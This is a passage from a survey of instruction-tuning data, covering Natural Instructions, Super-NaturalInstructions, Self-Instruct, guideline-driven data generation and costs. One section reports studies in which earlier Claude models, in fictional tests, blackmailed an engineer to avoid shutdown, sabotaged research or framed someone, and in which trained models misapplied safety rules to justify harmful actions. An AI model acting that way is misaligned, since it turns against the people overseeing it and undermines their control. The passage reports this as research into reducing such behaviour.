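| With things to avoid | 33 | 24 | 4 | 24 | 58 | 9 | 25 |
| With emphasis and caution | 38 | 23 | 16 | 26 | 49 | 3 | 26 |
| With positive examples | 53 | 22 | 14 | 25 | 17 | 7 | 23 |
| With definition and positive examples | 51 | 23 | 56 | 25 | 37 | 6 | 33 |
| Everything | 46 | 25 | 52 | 25 | 35 | 7 | 32 |

The definition was the most useful part overall. It helped most with classification, where it raised the score from 7 to 50, probably because it often lists the allowed answers and explains what they mean, which is hard to work out from a few examples. Positive examples helped most with tasks that involved writing questions, where a model can imitate the form of the examples.

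Adding the list of things to avoid helped most on tasks that make small changes to a text, where it raised the score from 34 to 58. With the full instructions, the score was only 35, so parts of the instructions can interfere with each other, at least for a model this small. None of the instructions helped with verification. Mishra and colleagues suggest that verification differs too much from the other tasks. The dataset also has only two verification tasks, so holding out both left none to train on.

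Including negative examples in the instructions lowered BART's score from 35 to 32 and GPT-3's from 44 to 24. GPT-3 therefore scored below BART with negative examples, although it led by nine points without them. In the other splits, BART lost at most two points.

It is unclear why negative examples hurt performance. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work on the difficulty of learning from them. Another possible reason is that a language model tends to continue patterns in its prompt, and a negative example looks just like a positive one apart from its heading and explanation. This would fit GPT-3's larger drop, since it was not trained on these tasks and so had no chance to learn the difference.

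The guidelines, which were written for crowdworkers, also worked poorly with GPT-3 until they were heavily edited. On one task from each of four datasets, GPT-3 scored between 4 and 13 with the original guidelines and between 18 and 51 with the rewritten ones. The rewriting cut their average length from 2,500 tokens to 950, separated the task from the other steps and left out the negative examples. The experiment doesn't show which of these changes mattered most.

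### Super-NaturalInstructions

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), the next version, was much larger, with 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages and about five million pairs. Its 88 contributors worked on language processing, and some were students who took part for a class project. They answered a public call and submitted tasks through GitHub, a site for sharing code.

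Each task went through up to three checks. First, a program checked for problems such as duplicate examples and very uneven labels. One or two other contributors then reviewed the instructions until they were satisfied, which usually took four to six rounds over several days. Finally, three crowdworkers commented on each English task, and one of the researchers used their comments to improve it. Tasks in other languages skipped this last check because good crowdworkers were hard to find.

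The team simplified the schema to a definition, positive examples and negative examples, with short explanations. They merged the lists of things to avoid and points to emphasise into the definition, and dropped the title and prompt. By the team's count, the average definition has 57 words, against 134 in Natural Instructions, 25 in the Public Pool of Prompts and 8 in FLAN. The instructions are therefore much more detailed than most templates, but far from complete guidelines.

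It is unclear how many of these instructions came from real guidelines. Wang and colleagues call them "expert-written", but they also encouraged contributors to reuse a dataset's original instructions when they could get them, and don't report how often this happened. Contributors made up some tasks, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string of letters, so those tasks can't have had crowdworkers' guidelines. *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (Wang, 2025), the lead researcher's dissertation, describes the instructions as longer and more natural because researchers had used them to collect datasets. That fits Natural Instructions well but can be true of only part of the larger collection, which is best described as a mixture of adapted guidelines and new instructions by people in the field.

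Like the pairs in Natural Instructions, these come mostly from human work. Wang writes that they were taken from existing datasets or other sources of human annotations, though a program could produce the answers for made-up tasks such as the palindromes.

### Tk-Instruct

The team tuned T5 on this collection to make Tk-Instruct, whose largest English version has 11 billion weights. They held out 12 types of task for testing and removed any training task that came from the same dataset as a test task, which makes the test stricter than the random split of Natural Instructions. This left 757 English tasks for training and 119 for testing. Each prompt had a definition of the task and two positive examples. Crowdworkers also compared some of the answers with the reference answers.

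| Model | ROUGE-L on unseen English tasks | Answers at least as good as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer from an example in the prompt | 28.5 | – |
| T5 before instruction tuning | 30.2 | – |
| T0 | 32.3 | 40% |
| GPT-3 | 45.0 | – |
| InstructGPT | 52.1 | 65% |
| Tk-Instruct | 62.0 | 77% |
| T5 trained on the test tasks | 74.3 | – |

Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT, which had 16 times as many weights. A multilingual version also outscored InstructGPT on 35 non-English tasks, 66.1 to 52.8. Copying the answer from an example scored 50.3 on those tasks, so InstructGPT did only slightly better than copying.

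These results don't show that Tk-Instruct is a better assistant than InstructGPT, because its training and test instructions came from the same project and had the same format, and most of the answers were short. InstructGPT had trained on customers' requests. Training on Super-NaturalInstructions also produced the lowest MMLU score among the collections that Longpre and colleagues compared.

T0's low score is also partly due to format. Kung and Peng found that only 65% of T0's answers to classification tasks were among the allowed ones. When they made T0 choose an allowed answer, its score rose from 34% to 51%, slightly above the score of a small Tk-Instruct model under the same restriction.

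Wang and colleagues also varied the parts of the instruction, using a Tk-Instruct model with 3 billion weights:

| Instruction in training and testing | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Name of the dataset and type of task | 21.2 |
| Definition | 45.0 |
| Two positive examples | 49.3 |
| Definition and two positive examples | 54.3 |
| The same, with two negative examples | 54.3 |
| The same, with negative examples and explanations | 52.6 |
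| Definition and four positive examples | 53.5 |

The definition and the positive examples together clearly worked better than either alone. Wang and colleagues write that negative examples, the part of the guidelines that templates most obviously lack, "help a little bit", but the scores with and without them are identical. The damage that Mishra and colleagues saw from negative examples had disappeared, perhaps because the model was larger and had been trained on many more tasks.

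Models trained only on definitions did badly when the prompt contained only examples, and vice versa. Training on both made a model much less sensitive to the format of the prompt.

### More tasks or more examples per task

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between covering more tasks and collecting more pairs for each. Wang and colleagues tested both with the 3-billion-weight model. Its score rose from 48.4 with 128 training tasks to 54.3 with all 757, increasing by a similar amount each time the number of tasks doubled.

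The team concluded that performance saturated at 64 pairs per task. The score peaked at 54.7, then stayed between 53.2 and 53.7 as they added more pairs. For 757 tasks, that is about 48,000 pairs, or roughly 1% of the collection. Most of the five million pairs therefore did little for performance on unseen tasks, although they could still help someone who wants a model for one of the training tasks.

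Training on more tasks could also make up for a smaller model. A T5 model with 770 million weights scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks, almost the same as the 3-billion-weight model trained on 128 tasks. This is a reason to collect guidelines from many different projects rather than a large amount of data from a few.

### How much of a definition a model uses

In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) tested whether long definitions are valuable because of their detail, using the English tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions. They labeled each sentence of every definition by its purpose, such as describing the input or explaining a label. They then removed one kind of content from all the definitions and retrained the model. The prompts always kept two worked examples.

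| Definition | T5, 770 million weights | T5, 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 47.6 | 53.6 |
| Without extra details | 48.0 | 52.2 |
| Without any description of the input | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Without information about labels | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| Words in random order | 45.3 | 48.6 |
| Only basic facts about the task and a list of labels | 46.8 | 53.2 |
| None | 43.6 | 44.3 |

The extra details made up 44% of the text, and removing them lowered the larger model's score by only about one and a half points. Removing the information about labels hurt performance as much as removing the whole definition. A short form that gave the category, subject area, type of reasoning and allowed labels worked nearly as well as the full text. In another experiment, a program removed about 60% of the tokens from the definitions, and the larger model's score rose by around three points.

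The instructions should both list the labels and explain them. When a test task used labels that the model had not seen in training, removing the list lowered the score by about 16 points. When the labels were familiar, removing the list made no difference, but removing the explanations lowered the score by 13 points. Even familiar labels need explaining because a word such as "yes" means something different in each task.

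Kung and Peng found something similar with the worked examples. They trained a model on prompts that presented negative examples from Super-NaturalInstructions as correct. With up to 50 training pairs per task, the model did almost as well as one trained with correct examples, though the correct examples were slightly better with 200 pairs. The model had apparently learned mainly what an answer should look like. Wrong examples in the test prompt did lower the scores, so the model wasn't ignoring examples altogether.

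Yin and colleagues found signs that larger models use more of the text. Removing the extra details hurt the larger T5 but not BART or the smaller T5. The larger T5 was also the only model whose score fell by more than a point when input descriptions were removed. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the experiments can't establish whether a modern model benefits from detailed guidelines.

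### Guidelines with newer models

Later results are mixed. Srivastava, Pati and Yao (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning LLMs for Event Extraction with Annotation Guidelines*, trained an instruct version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to find events in news text and identify their participants, such as the person extradited and the authority that sent them. They added guidelines to the instructions, using either the original human ones or new ones that GPT-4o had written from labelled examples.

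They also tried adding negative samples to the training data. Each one pairs a sentence with an event type it doesn't contain, and the correct response is an empty list. These samples are different from negative examples in an instruction. The table gives scores out of 100 for identifying event participants and their roles in ACE05, a standard dataset for the task.

| Guidelines in the instruction | Without negative samples | With negative samples |
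|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 62.0 |
| Human-written | 28.6 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4o, five versions that contrast event types | 32.8 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4o, the same five merged into one | 28.3 | 39.3 |

The human guidelines didn't help, and with negative samples they made results considerably worse. Srivastava and colleagues point out that these guidelines don't contrast similar events. For example, an extradition and an ordinary journey both move a person, but the guidelines omit the fact that only an extradition has legal force. Having several wordings may matter more than including contrasts, though. The merged GPT-4o guidelines contained plenty of contrasts and did about as badly as the human ones. Both had a single fixed wording, which a model can overfit. The human guidelines might have done better if the researchers had reworded them several times.

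Negative samples, which ask about a type of event the sentence doesn't contain, helped far more than any guidelines on this dataset. In testing, the researchers asked the model about every type of event for each sentence, and without negative samples it had little practice at answering that there was no such event. So it seems easier to teach a model what to leave out with negative samples than by describing it in the instruction.

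Guidelines helped more when data was scarce or the categories were finer. With 2,000 training examples and no negative samples, the human guidelines raised the ACE05 score from 3.7 to 14.8. On RichERE, which has more detailed event types and no human guidelines, the contrasting GPT-4o guidelines raised the score from 31.6 to 57.1 even with negative samples. These experiments started from an instruct model and trained it for one job, so the results apply more to single-task fine-tuning than to making a general assistant.

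Including guidelines written for human annotators in the prompt can greatly improve a strong model's labels without further training. Kim and colleagues asked three models to mark disease names in medical abstracts, and counted an answer as correct only if both the type and the exact boundaries matched. Adding the original guidelines raised GPT-5's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0.46 to 0.73. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 0.40 to 0.63, and DeepSeek's reasoning model from 0.31 to 0.55. The guidelines presumably helped by supplying the project's conventions for what to mark, which the models couldn't infer from general knowledge of diseases. On a dataset of chemicals and diseases, where GPT-5 already scored 0.80 without guidelines, adding them raised its score by only 0.05.

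## Guidelines given to a language model that writes the data

Kim and colleagues found that a strong model labels text much better with the annotation guidelines in its prompt. A developer can therefore give the guidelines to a model instead of crowdworkers, and use what it writes as training data. The full procedure has four steps:

1. The developer puts the guidelines and a few worked examples into the model's prompt.
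2. The model writes candidates, each with an instruction, any input it needs and a response.
3. A program or another model removes candidates that are duplicates, have the wrong format or break the guidelines.
4. People read a sample. If they find a recurring mistake, the developer changes the guidelines and repeats the process.

The second step can involve three jobs. Suppose a shop wants to train a model to answer emails about refunds and already has written rules for its staff. A language model could invent customer emails, write replies that follow the rules, or read real emails and label each claim as valid or invalid under the rules. The shop can use a different model for each job, or leave one of them to people.

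Inventing the instructions seems to be the easiest job to hand over to a language model. In *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) trained the same 11-billion-weight T5 model separately on three sets of 2,000 generated examples. When an instruct version of GPT-3 wrote all the data, the trained model scored 48.7 on tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. When plain GPT-3 wrote the instructions and inputs and the instruct version wrote only the responses, the score was 44.2. When plain GPT-3 wrote the responses too, the score was 4.1. Its responses often began with the right answer but then repeated themselves or went off topic.

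A base model can still write usable responses if the prompt includes worked examples of responses. Honovich and colleagues gave GPT-3 none, but *Self-Instruct* (2023) used them, and plain GPT-3 did every job well enough to produce useful training data.

### Unnatural Instructions and Self-Instruct

These two early projects gave the model examples to imitate, but no guidelines on what makes a good example. For Unnatural Instructions, the prompt contained three tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions under the headings "Example 1" to "Example 3", followed by the heading "Example 4", under which the model wrote a new task. The researchers used five sets of three tasks, so they generated the whole dataset from 15 examples.

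Each new task had an instruction, an input and a list of constraints on the answer, such as the allowed labels. The model wrote the response in a separate step. It chose its words with a lot of randomness when inventing tasks, to make them varied, and with none when responding, to make the answers accurate. Writing the task and the response in one step lowered the score of the model trained on the data from 46.9 to 45.2, and removing the constraints lowered it to 41.7.

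After removing malformed tasks and duplicates, Honovich and colleagues had 68,478 examples, of which they used 64,000 for training. They then had the model rephrase each instruction, usually in two ways, which brought the total to 240,670.

Self-Instruct started with 175 tasks written by the researchers and their labmates. Each prompt gave GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by people and two that it had generated earlier, and GPT-3 wrote new ones. An instruction joined the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7. GPT-3 then wrote the inputs and responses. For classification tasks, it chose the label first and then wrote an input to match, because one label dominated when it wrote the inputs first. When it did this for a task on detecting grammatical errors, for instance, most of its sentences had no errors.

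In both projects, the researchers checked 200 examples by hand:

| | Unnatural Instructions | Self-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the data | Instruct version of GPT-3 | Plain GPT-3 |
| Examples written by people | 15 | 175 |
| Size | 68,478 examples, or 240,670 with rephrasing | 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples |
| Entirely correct in the sample | 56.5% | 54% |

Nearly half the examples in Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions had errors. In Self-Instruct, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the responses were acceptable. In Unnatural Instructions, 4.5% of examples had an incomprehensible instruction, 17.5% had an input that didn't fit the instruction, and 21.5% had a wrong response.

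Honovich and colleagues argue that many of the faulty examples are still useful. In one, the instruction referred to a list of countries and capitals, but the input was only a clue about a capital city on two continents. They considered the response, Istanbul, a good match for the clue. Istanbul lies on two continents, but the capital of Turkey is Ankara, so the researchers missed a second error in an example they chose to discuss.

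Despite these errors, the data worked about as well as data written by people when Honovich and colleagues trained T5 on equal amounts of each. LMentry, in the last column, tests basic language skills.

| Training data | Super-NaturalInstructions | T0's unseen tasks | BIG-Bench Hard, original format | LMentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.2 | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| 64,000 from Super-NaturalInstructions | 54.0 | 44.0 | 10.2 | 34.6 |
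| 64,000 from Unnatural Instructions | 51.9 | 45.7 | 16.0 | 42.0 |
| All 240,670, with rephrasing | 49.3 | 49.0 | 28.1 | 50.7 |

The human data gave the best results only on tests from its own collection. But the large gap on BIG-Bench Hard was mostly due to format. When the same tasks were written as questions, all three tuned models scored between 29 and 30.

Self-Instruct trained GPT-3 on its own output. Prompted with only the definition of each task, GPT-3 scored 6.8 on the unseen tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions before this training and 39.9 after it, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. Wang and colleagues had already gotten 45.0 from plain GPT-3 on these tasks by adding two worked examples to each prompt. The training therefore probably taught GPT-3 mainly to answer a request without examples and then stop.

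The result on more realistic requests is better evidence that the method works. The team wrote 252 requests on topics such as email and social media, and rated the answers themselves. The tuned model gave acceptable answers only about 5 percentage points less often than the early InstructGPT. When a stronger OpenAI model rewrote all the responses in the training data, performance improved by another 10%. Several later datasets, including Alpaca, are based on this method.

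### GuideX writes a guideline for each document

De La Fuente, Sainz and colleagues (2025), in *GUIDEX*, had a model write the guidelines as well as the examples. Their data trains models for information extraction, which means finding items of a given type in a text, such as diseases or politicians. Take a short passage about software for AI research:

1. The model summarises the main points, including that researchers use the frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch.
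2. It organises the information into records. The record for TensorFlow gives Google as the developer and suitability for large-scale production as the main feature.
3. It writes a guideline for each type of item. Here it defines "machine learning framework" and explains the fields for name, developer and feature.
4. It extracts every item in the passage that fits the guidelines.

The guidelines and extracted items are written as code, so a program can run them together and discard any example that uses an undefined type or a wrong field. This check catches inconsistencies but not factual mistakes. If the model wrote that Google developed PyTorch, the code would still run. The model bases the guidelines on the items it has already found, so they can't be used to find types of items it overlooked.

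De La Fuente and colleagues used a 70-billion-weight Llama model to process about 10,000 educational web pages. The resulting dataset has 28,677 different labels, each used in fewer than two documents on average. They then trained an 8-billion-weight Llama base model and tested it on seven datasets it had not trained on, from fields such as politics, music and restaurants.

Training on GuideX alone raised the average F1 score from 30.1 to 37.1, though the score for films fell from 40.9 to 31.6. Training on human-labelled data from other fields instead gave an average of 62.8, and training on GuideX first and then on the human-labelled data gave 64.2. That last gain is small, since the averages varied by about a point between runs.

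The benefit was largest for narrowly defined labels. Adding GuideX to the human data raised the score for "scientist" from 38 to 51, because the model labeled fewer scientists with the more general "person". The score for "other" fell from 16 to 13 in music and from 23 to 21 in literature. It is hard to write a useful guideline for a category that contains whatever is left over.

### What had to change in guidelines written for people

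The medical abstracts that Kim and colleagues used come from the NCBI Disease Corpus, which sorts disease names into four categories. An earlier study had given GPT-4o the guidelines for the same corpus. In both studies, the researchers also had the model revise the guidelines after comparing its labels with the human ones. The table gives F1 scores for exact matches. The columns come from separate studies, so the two models can be compared only roughly.

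| What the prompt contained | GPT-4o (2025) | GPT-5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the task | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Original guidelines | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Guidelines revised by the model | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Guidelines revised by an expert using the model's error report | 0.58 | – |

In the GPT-4o study, *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, many errors came from conventions that the guidelines did not explain clearly enough for a model. The corpus counts "tumour" as a disease because the medical vocabulary it is based on does, but GPT-4o often left the word unmarked. GPT-4o also made errors on "adenomatous polyposis coli", which is the name of both a disease and a gene. The corpus abbreviates myotonic dystrophy as DM because MD already stood for muscular dystrophy, but GPT-4o associated myotonic dystrophy with MD.

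Under the most lenient scoring, which ignores categories and accepts partial overlaps, GPT-4o scored 0.74 without guidelines and 0.78 with them. So the model could already find most disease names, which supports the idea that guidelines mainly supply a project's conventions.

Kim and colleagues made the revision more systematic. The model labels ten abstracts, and a program finds the most common type of disagreement with the human labels. The model then writes a rule to fix it, with exceptions, and adds it to the guidelines. The cycle repeats until the score stops rising. In one case, GPT-5 had been skipping symptoms in lists, such as "anemia, lymphadenopathy, rash" in a description of a syndrome. After it added a rule to mark each one, missed mentions of this category fell from seven to one.

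A new rule can also cause new errors. After the revision, GPT-5 wrongly marked part of a sentence about a disorder "characterized by copper accumulation". In the earlier study, the expert's revision raised the score for diseases used as modifiers from 0.22 to 0.51, but lowered the score for phrases that combine several diseases from 0.42 to 0.07.

On 100 other abstracts, the revised guidelines raised F1 by only 0.01 to 0.03, depending on the model. GPT-5 found only 565 of the 791 disease mentions. Neither study trained a model on the labels, but a developer who did would be teaching it to miss more than a quarter of disease mentions. A person would need to correct the labels first, or at least check the kinds of mention that the labeling model tends to miss.

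### Optimsyn scores a rubric by its effect on training

A guideline that looks sensible can still produce data that does little to improve a model. *OPTIMSYN* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained a model to write rubrics, which are short guidelines for a good question and answer, and rewarded it according to how useful the resulting data was.

The rubric writer is an 8-billion-weight Qwen model. It reads a document and writes five different rubrics for it. A much larger Qwen model follows each rubric to write one question-answer pair. The reward depends on how training on that pair would affect the target model, an 8-billion-weight Qwen base model. Training the target separately on every pair would take far too long, so Fan and colleagues estimate the effect:

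Influence = Σ ηᵢ cos(gᵢ, uᵢ)

Here i is an epoch of a short trial run, and ηᵢ is the average learning rate in that epoch. The gradient gᵢ shows how each weight affects the loss on a set of test-like questions, and uᵢ is the corresponding direction for the new pair, adjusted as the training program would adjust it. The cosine ranges from −1, when the two directions are opposite, to 1, when they are the same, which means training on the pair should also lower the loss on the test-like questions. A pair that fails basic checks on format and safety gets a fixed penalty instead. Reinforcement learning then makes the rubric writer more likely to produce rubrics that score well.

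The influence scores are a reasonable but imprecise guide to usefulness. When Fan and colleagues trained the target model on random subsets of 2,000 pairs, the scores explained 57% of the variation in accuracy.

They also replaced the influence score with two other measures of quality. QuRating uses a language model's judgements of style, expertise, accuracy and educational value. Meta-rater combines ratings of professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. All the scores below are percentages on medical tests.

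| Signal | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | Humanity's Last Exam | HealthBench | PubMedQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no tuning | 46.0 | 28.1 | 10.4 | 70.1 | 65.9 | 51.5 |
| QuRating | 49.5 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 71.1 | 73.6 | 55.3 |
| Meta-rater | 53.2 | 34.7 | 9.1 | 75.6 | 75.7 | 52.5 |
| Influence | 57.0 | 38.3 | 10.8 | 74.8 | 80.7 | 58.8 |

The MedQA column isn't a fair test of the method, because the team used the MedQA test questions to calculate the influence scores, so the rubric writer was rewarded for data that helped with those questions. The influence method came first on three of the other five tests, which is good evidence for it, but it doesn't produce the best model of this size for every purpose. For example, Qwen's own instruct model scored 87.7% on HealthBench.

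After training, the rubrics became more specific to the document. For example, a rubric for a passage on medieval hospitals suggests comparing small hospices with large city hospitals and names examples that the answer could cite. Rubrics can still contain serious mistakes. Fan and colleagues also print one that calls for a question about medieval hospitals but an answer about political games in organisations.

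### Responses written from rules of conduct

Some AI companies publish a long document on how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a model specification. These documents can also serve as guidelines for writing training data, but they cover general conduct rather than a specific task.

A common method is to put the rules in the prompt while a model writes the responses, then remove them before training. The trained model learns to respond that way without seeing the rules. In a recent version, described in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 wrote questions to which one of the rules applied, and gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, answered them with a constitution containing the rules in its prompt. The researchers kept only examples whose answer and reasoning were both consistent with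 the constitution.

A model can also revise a response after writing it. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) gives prompts for this. The model writes an answer, lists what is wrong with it under one principle, and rewrites it to fix those problems. Only the request and the final answer go into the training data. *Reflect* (2026) describes a system that revises answers while people are using it and saves the revisions. The researchers used 1,664 of these to tune GPT-4.1 Mini. Each original answer and its revision can also form a pair for preference training.

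Anthropic has published detailed results for a combination of the two methods. In fictional tests, earlier Claude models had sometimes done harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, wanted training data that would reduce this without resembling the tests. In their "difficult advice" data, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. They made it in six steps:

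1. Split the constitution into sections.
2. Generate situations in which a user needs help with a hard problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the message, using advice on what makes a good one, and improve it.
5. Have Claude respond, with extra instructions in its prompt to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude read the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the response to follow it as closely as possible.

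Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on this data and on several alternatives, and measured how often it misbehaved in tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, keeping only responses with good behaviour | 15% |
| The same, with instructions about ethics in the prompt during writing | about 3% |
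| Difficult advice, all six steps | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | 19% |

The model behaved well in every response in the second row, but training on these responses helped little. Training on the responses in the third row, which also explained why the model acted as it did, helped much more. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from examples of the behaviour alone. The results fit this conclusion, but rewriting a response may also improve it in other ways, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

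Nearly all the benefit of the six steps depended on the final rewrite. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the data, and the team expects that newer models could combine some of the steps.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in the original test. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the constitution data, because Anthropic also changed other parts of the training, and Haiku 4.5 had trained on scenarios similar to the test.

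### Rules that the examples don't make clear

Responses that follow a guideline perfectly can still fail to teach it, because they may fit other rules just as well. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a Llama base model on the same conversations, in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Before that, they trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

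Li and colleagues then compared three versions of a specification with the same five rules. For each version, they trained models on documents about the specification and then on responses that followed it. With the rules alone, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model misapplied its safety rules to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding detailed subrules reduced this to 12%, while adding explanations of similar length instead reduced it to 2%. Including the reasons in a guideline therefore seems worthwhile, at least for rules of conduct. But the models were also trained on documents about the rules, so the result may not hold for training on responses alone.

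### Errors, habits and sameness

A model trained on generated data can pick up the mistakes and habits of the model that wrote it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided using Claude Opus 4 to write their data, although it was more capable than Claude Sonnet 4, because it misbehaved more often in their tests.

Filtering helps only if the filter can detect the fault. The team also tried choosing responses with the preference model that Anthropic used in RLHF, and this worked even less well than keeping every response in which Claude behaved properly. They think the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at identifying good behaviour in these situations.

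Small flaws in the examples can also spread through a whole dataset. Unnatural Instructions used five sets of three example tasks. In four sets, at least two of the tasks listed constraints on the answer, but in the fifth only one did. The model copied this pattern, and 1,376 of the 2,000 tasks it generated from the fifth set had no constraints. A model trained on the tasks from that set scored 41.9, while models trained on tasks from the other sets scored between 46 and 47.

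Generated data also becomes repetitive. In Self-Instruct, the model's responses to realistic requests barely improved beyond about 16,000 instructions, even though the similarity filter had removed close copies. That filter can miss repeated tasks when they are worded differently. With Optimsyn, the 8-billion-weight model stopped improving at 25,000 to 30,000 pairs and got slightly worse on some tests at 40,000, while a 14-billion-weight model generally kept improving. Rephrasing makes the wording more varied, as it did for Unnatural Instructions, but it doesn't add new tasks.

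### Who may use the output

Many methods that use one model to write data for another raise the licensing problem that led Databricks to collect Dolly 15k. Some companies also use technical means to prevent distillation, their term for others training on their models' output. Anthropic reports that it has cut the rate of distillation from its models by more than 90%.

Using a teacher model with downloadable weights avoids depending on a provider for access, though the model's licence may still set conditions. De La Fuente and colleagues chose Llama for GuideX so that others could reproduce the work, although some closed models did slightly better.

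Source documents can also be copyrighted. For Optimsyn's humanities data, Fan and colleagues used passages from 223 books, including current textbooks and bestsellers. They instructed the model to paraphrase instead of copying long passages. They release the rubrics and the generated pairs but not the books, and promise to remove material if a rights holder objects.

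## What each route costs and which gives the better model

A developer can have people write instruction-response pairs, put labelled datasets into templates, adapt annotation guidelines, or generate the data with a language model. These methods require very different amounts of human work per pair, and the most laborious one doesn't always produce the best model.

### Labour and prices

OpenAssistant's volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks, or about nine for each of the 69,614 assistant messages that Kilcher and colleagues count in the dataset. Only part of this work went into writing replies, since the tasks also produced 91,829 messages in the user's role and 461,292 quality ratings. If a task took two minutes on average, which is a guess, the project took about 21,000 hours, or 18 minutes for each assistant message.

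Adapting guidelines takes far less new work. Mishra and colleagues estimated how long they spent on each task in Natural Instructions:

| Step | Time per task |
|---|---|
| Find a dataset and contact its authors | 20–30 minutes |
| Read the guidelines | 10–15 minutes |
| Copy their content into the schema | 30–45 minutes |
| Edit for clarity and cut repetition | 2–3 hours |
| Write missing negative examples and explanations | 1–2 hours |
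| Extract inputs and outputs from the workers' annotations | 0.5–24 hours |
| Check the result | 0.25–2 hours |

These steps add up to between 4.75 and 32.5 hours, slightly less than the paper's totals of 6 to 34 hours in one place and 5 to 34 in another. The average task has about 3,160 pairs, so 5 to 34 hours is 6 to 39 seconds per pair. These figures exclude the work of the crowdworkers who wrote the responses and the researchers who wrote the original guidelines. A developer who can't get existing annotations has to pay for that work too.

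Templates take even less human time per example. Webson and colleagues report an average of 11.7 templates per dataset in the Public Pool of Prompts. Longpre and colleagues count 12 million examples in the part that T0 used, which covers 62 datasets. If those datasets had the average number of templates, they had about 725 in total, and each template produced roughly 16,500 examples. An hour spent writing and reviewing a template would then come to about a fifth of a second per example. The example counts are rough, though, since Longpre and colleagues also list 620,000 examples for Natural Instructions, while Mishra and colleagues report 193,000.

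When a model writes the responses, most of the cost is computing. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, took about 454,000 instructions that people had typed into chatbots and had two instruct models answer them. The smaller model, Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights, ran on a single Nvidia H100 processor. The larger, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, ran on a commercial service. The researchers dropped responses longer than 2,000 tokens, so the Llama dataset has at most 906 million response tokens. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, generating those responses would cost at most about $1,800. If people wrote them instead, at five minutes each, the work would take almost 38,000 hours and cost about $566,000 at $15 an hour.

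Training on the resulting data also takes fairly little compute. Most of the runs finished within 24 hours on four or eight H100s, or at most 192 GPU-hours each.

### The four methods side by side

The response lengths in the next table are average token counts from *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), which compares twelve open datasets.

| | People write the pairs | Templates | Annotation guidelines | A model generates the pairs |
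|---|---|---|---|---|
| New human work | About nine tasks per reply (OpenAssistant) | Perhaps a fraction of a second per pair (P3) | 6–39 seconds per pair (Natural Instructions) | 15 to 175 examples for a whole dataset |
| Variety | Many topics, but a few people write much of the data | Many research tasks, with repetitive wording | Research tasks, including steps such as writing wrong answers | Many topics, but more repetition as the dataset grows |
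| Response length | 91 (Dolly 15k), 213 (OpenAssistant) | 31 (Flan 2022) | 39 (Super-NaturalInstructions) | 24 (Unnatural Instructions), 65 (Alpaca) |
| Errors | Volunteers approved of about 81% of Aya's original pairs | Wrong labels in the source datasets, clumsy phrasing | People got over 96% of a sample right (Natural Instructions) | 44–46% of examples in two early datasets |
| Languages | 35 (OpenAssistant), 65 (Aya) | English only (P3), 46 (xP3) | 55 (Super-NaturalInstructions) | Those the teacher model writes well |
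| Licence | Open (OpenAssistant, Dolly 15k) | Depends on each source dataset | Depends on each source dataset | Depends on the provider's terms or the model's licence |

The error figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The error rates for generated data are also from 2022, when GPT-3 and its first instruct versions wrote the examples.

Templates can cover a language only if someone has labelled data in that language or translated labelled data into it. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the language proportions in xP3 closely follow those in the text BigScience used to pretrain BLOOM, so languages with little text on the web also have few instructions.

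### Contractors' demonstrations against FLAN and T0 data

To find out which data makes the better model, researchers have to train the same base model on each kind. Ouyang and colleagues tuned the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 separately on about a million templated examples from FLAN and about a million from T0. Contractors rated the models' answers to requests from OpenAI's customers from 1 to 7. Both tuned models scored higher than plain GPT-3 and about the same as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt. They scored lower than GPT-3 tuned on the contractors' demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, although each was trained on more than 70 times as many examples.

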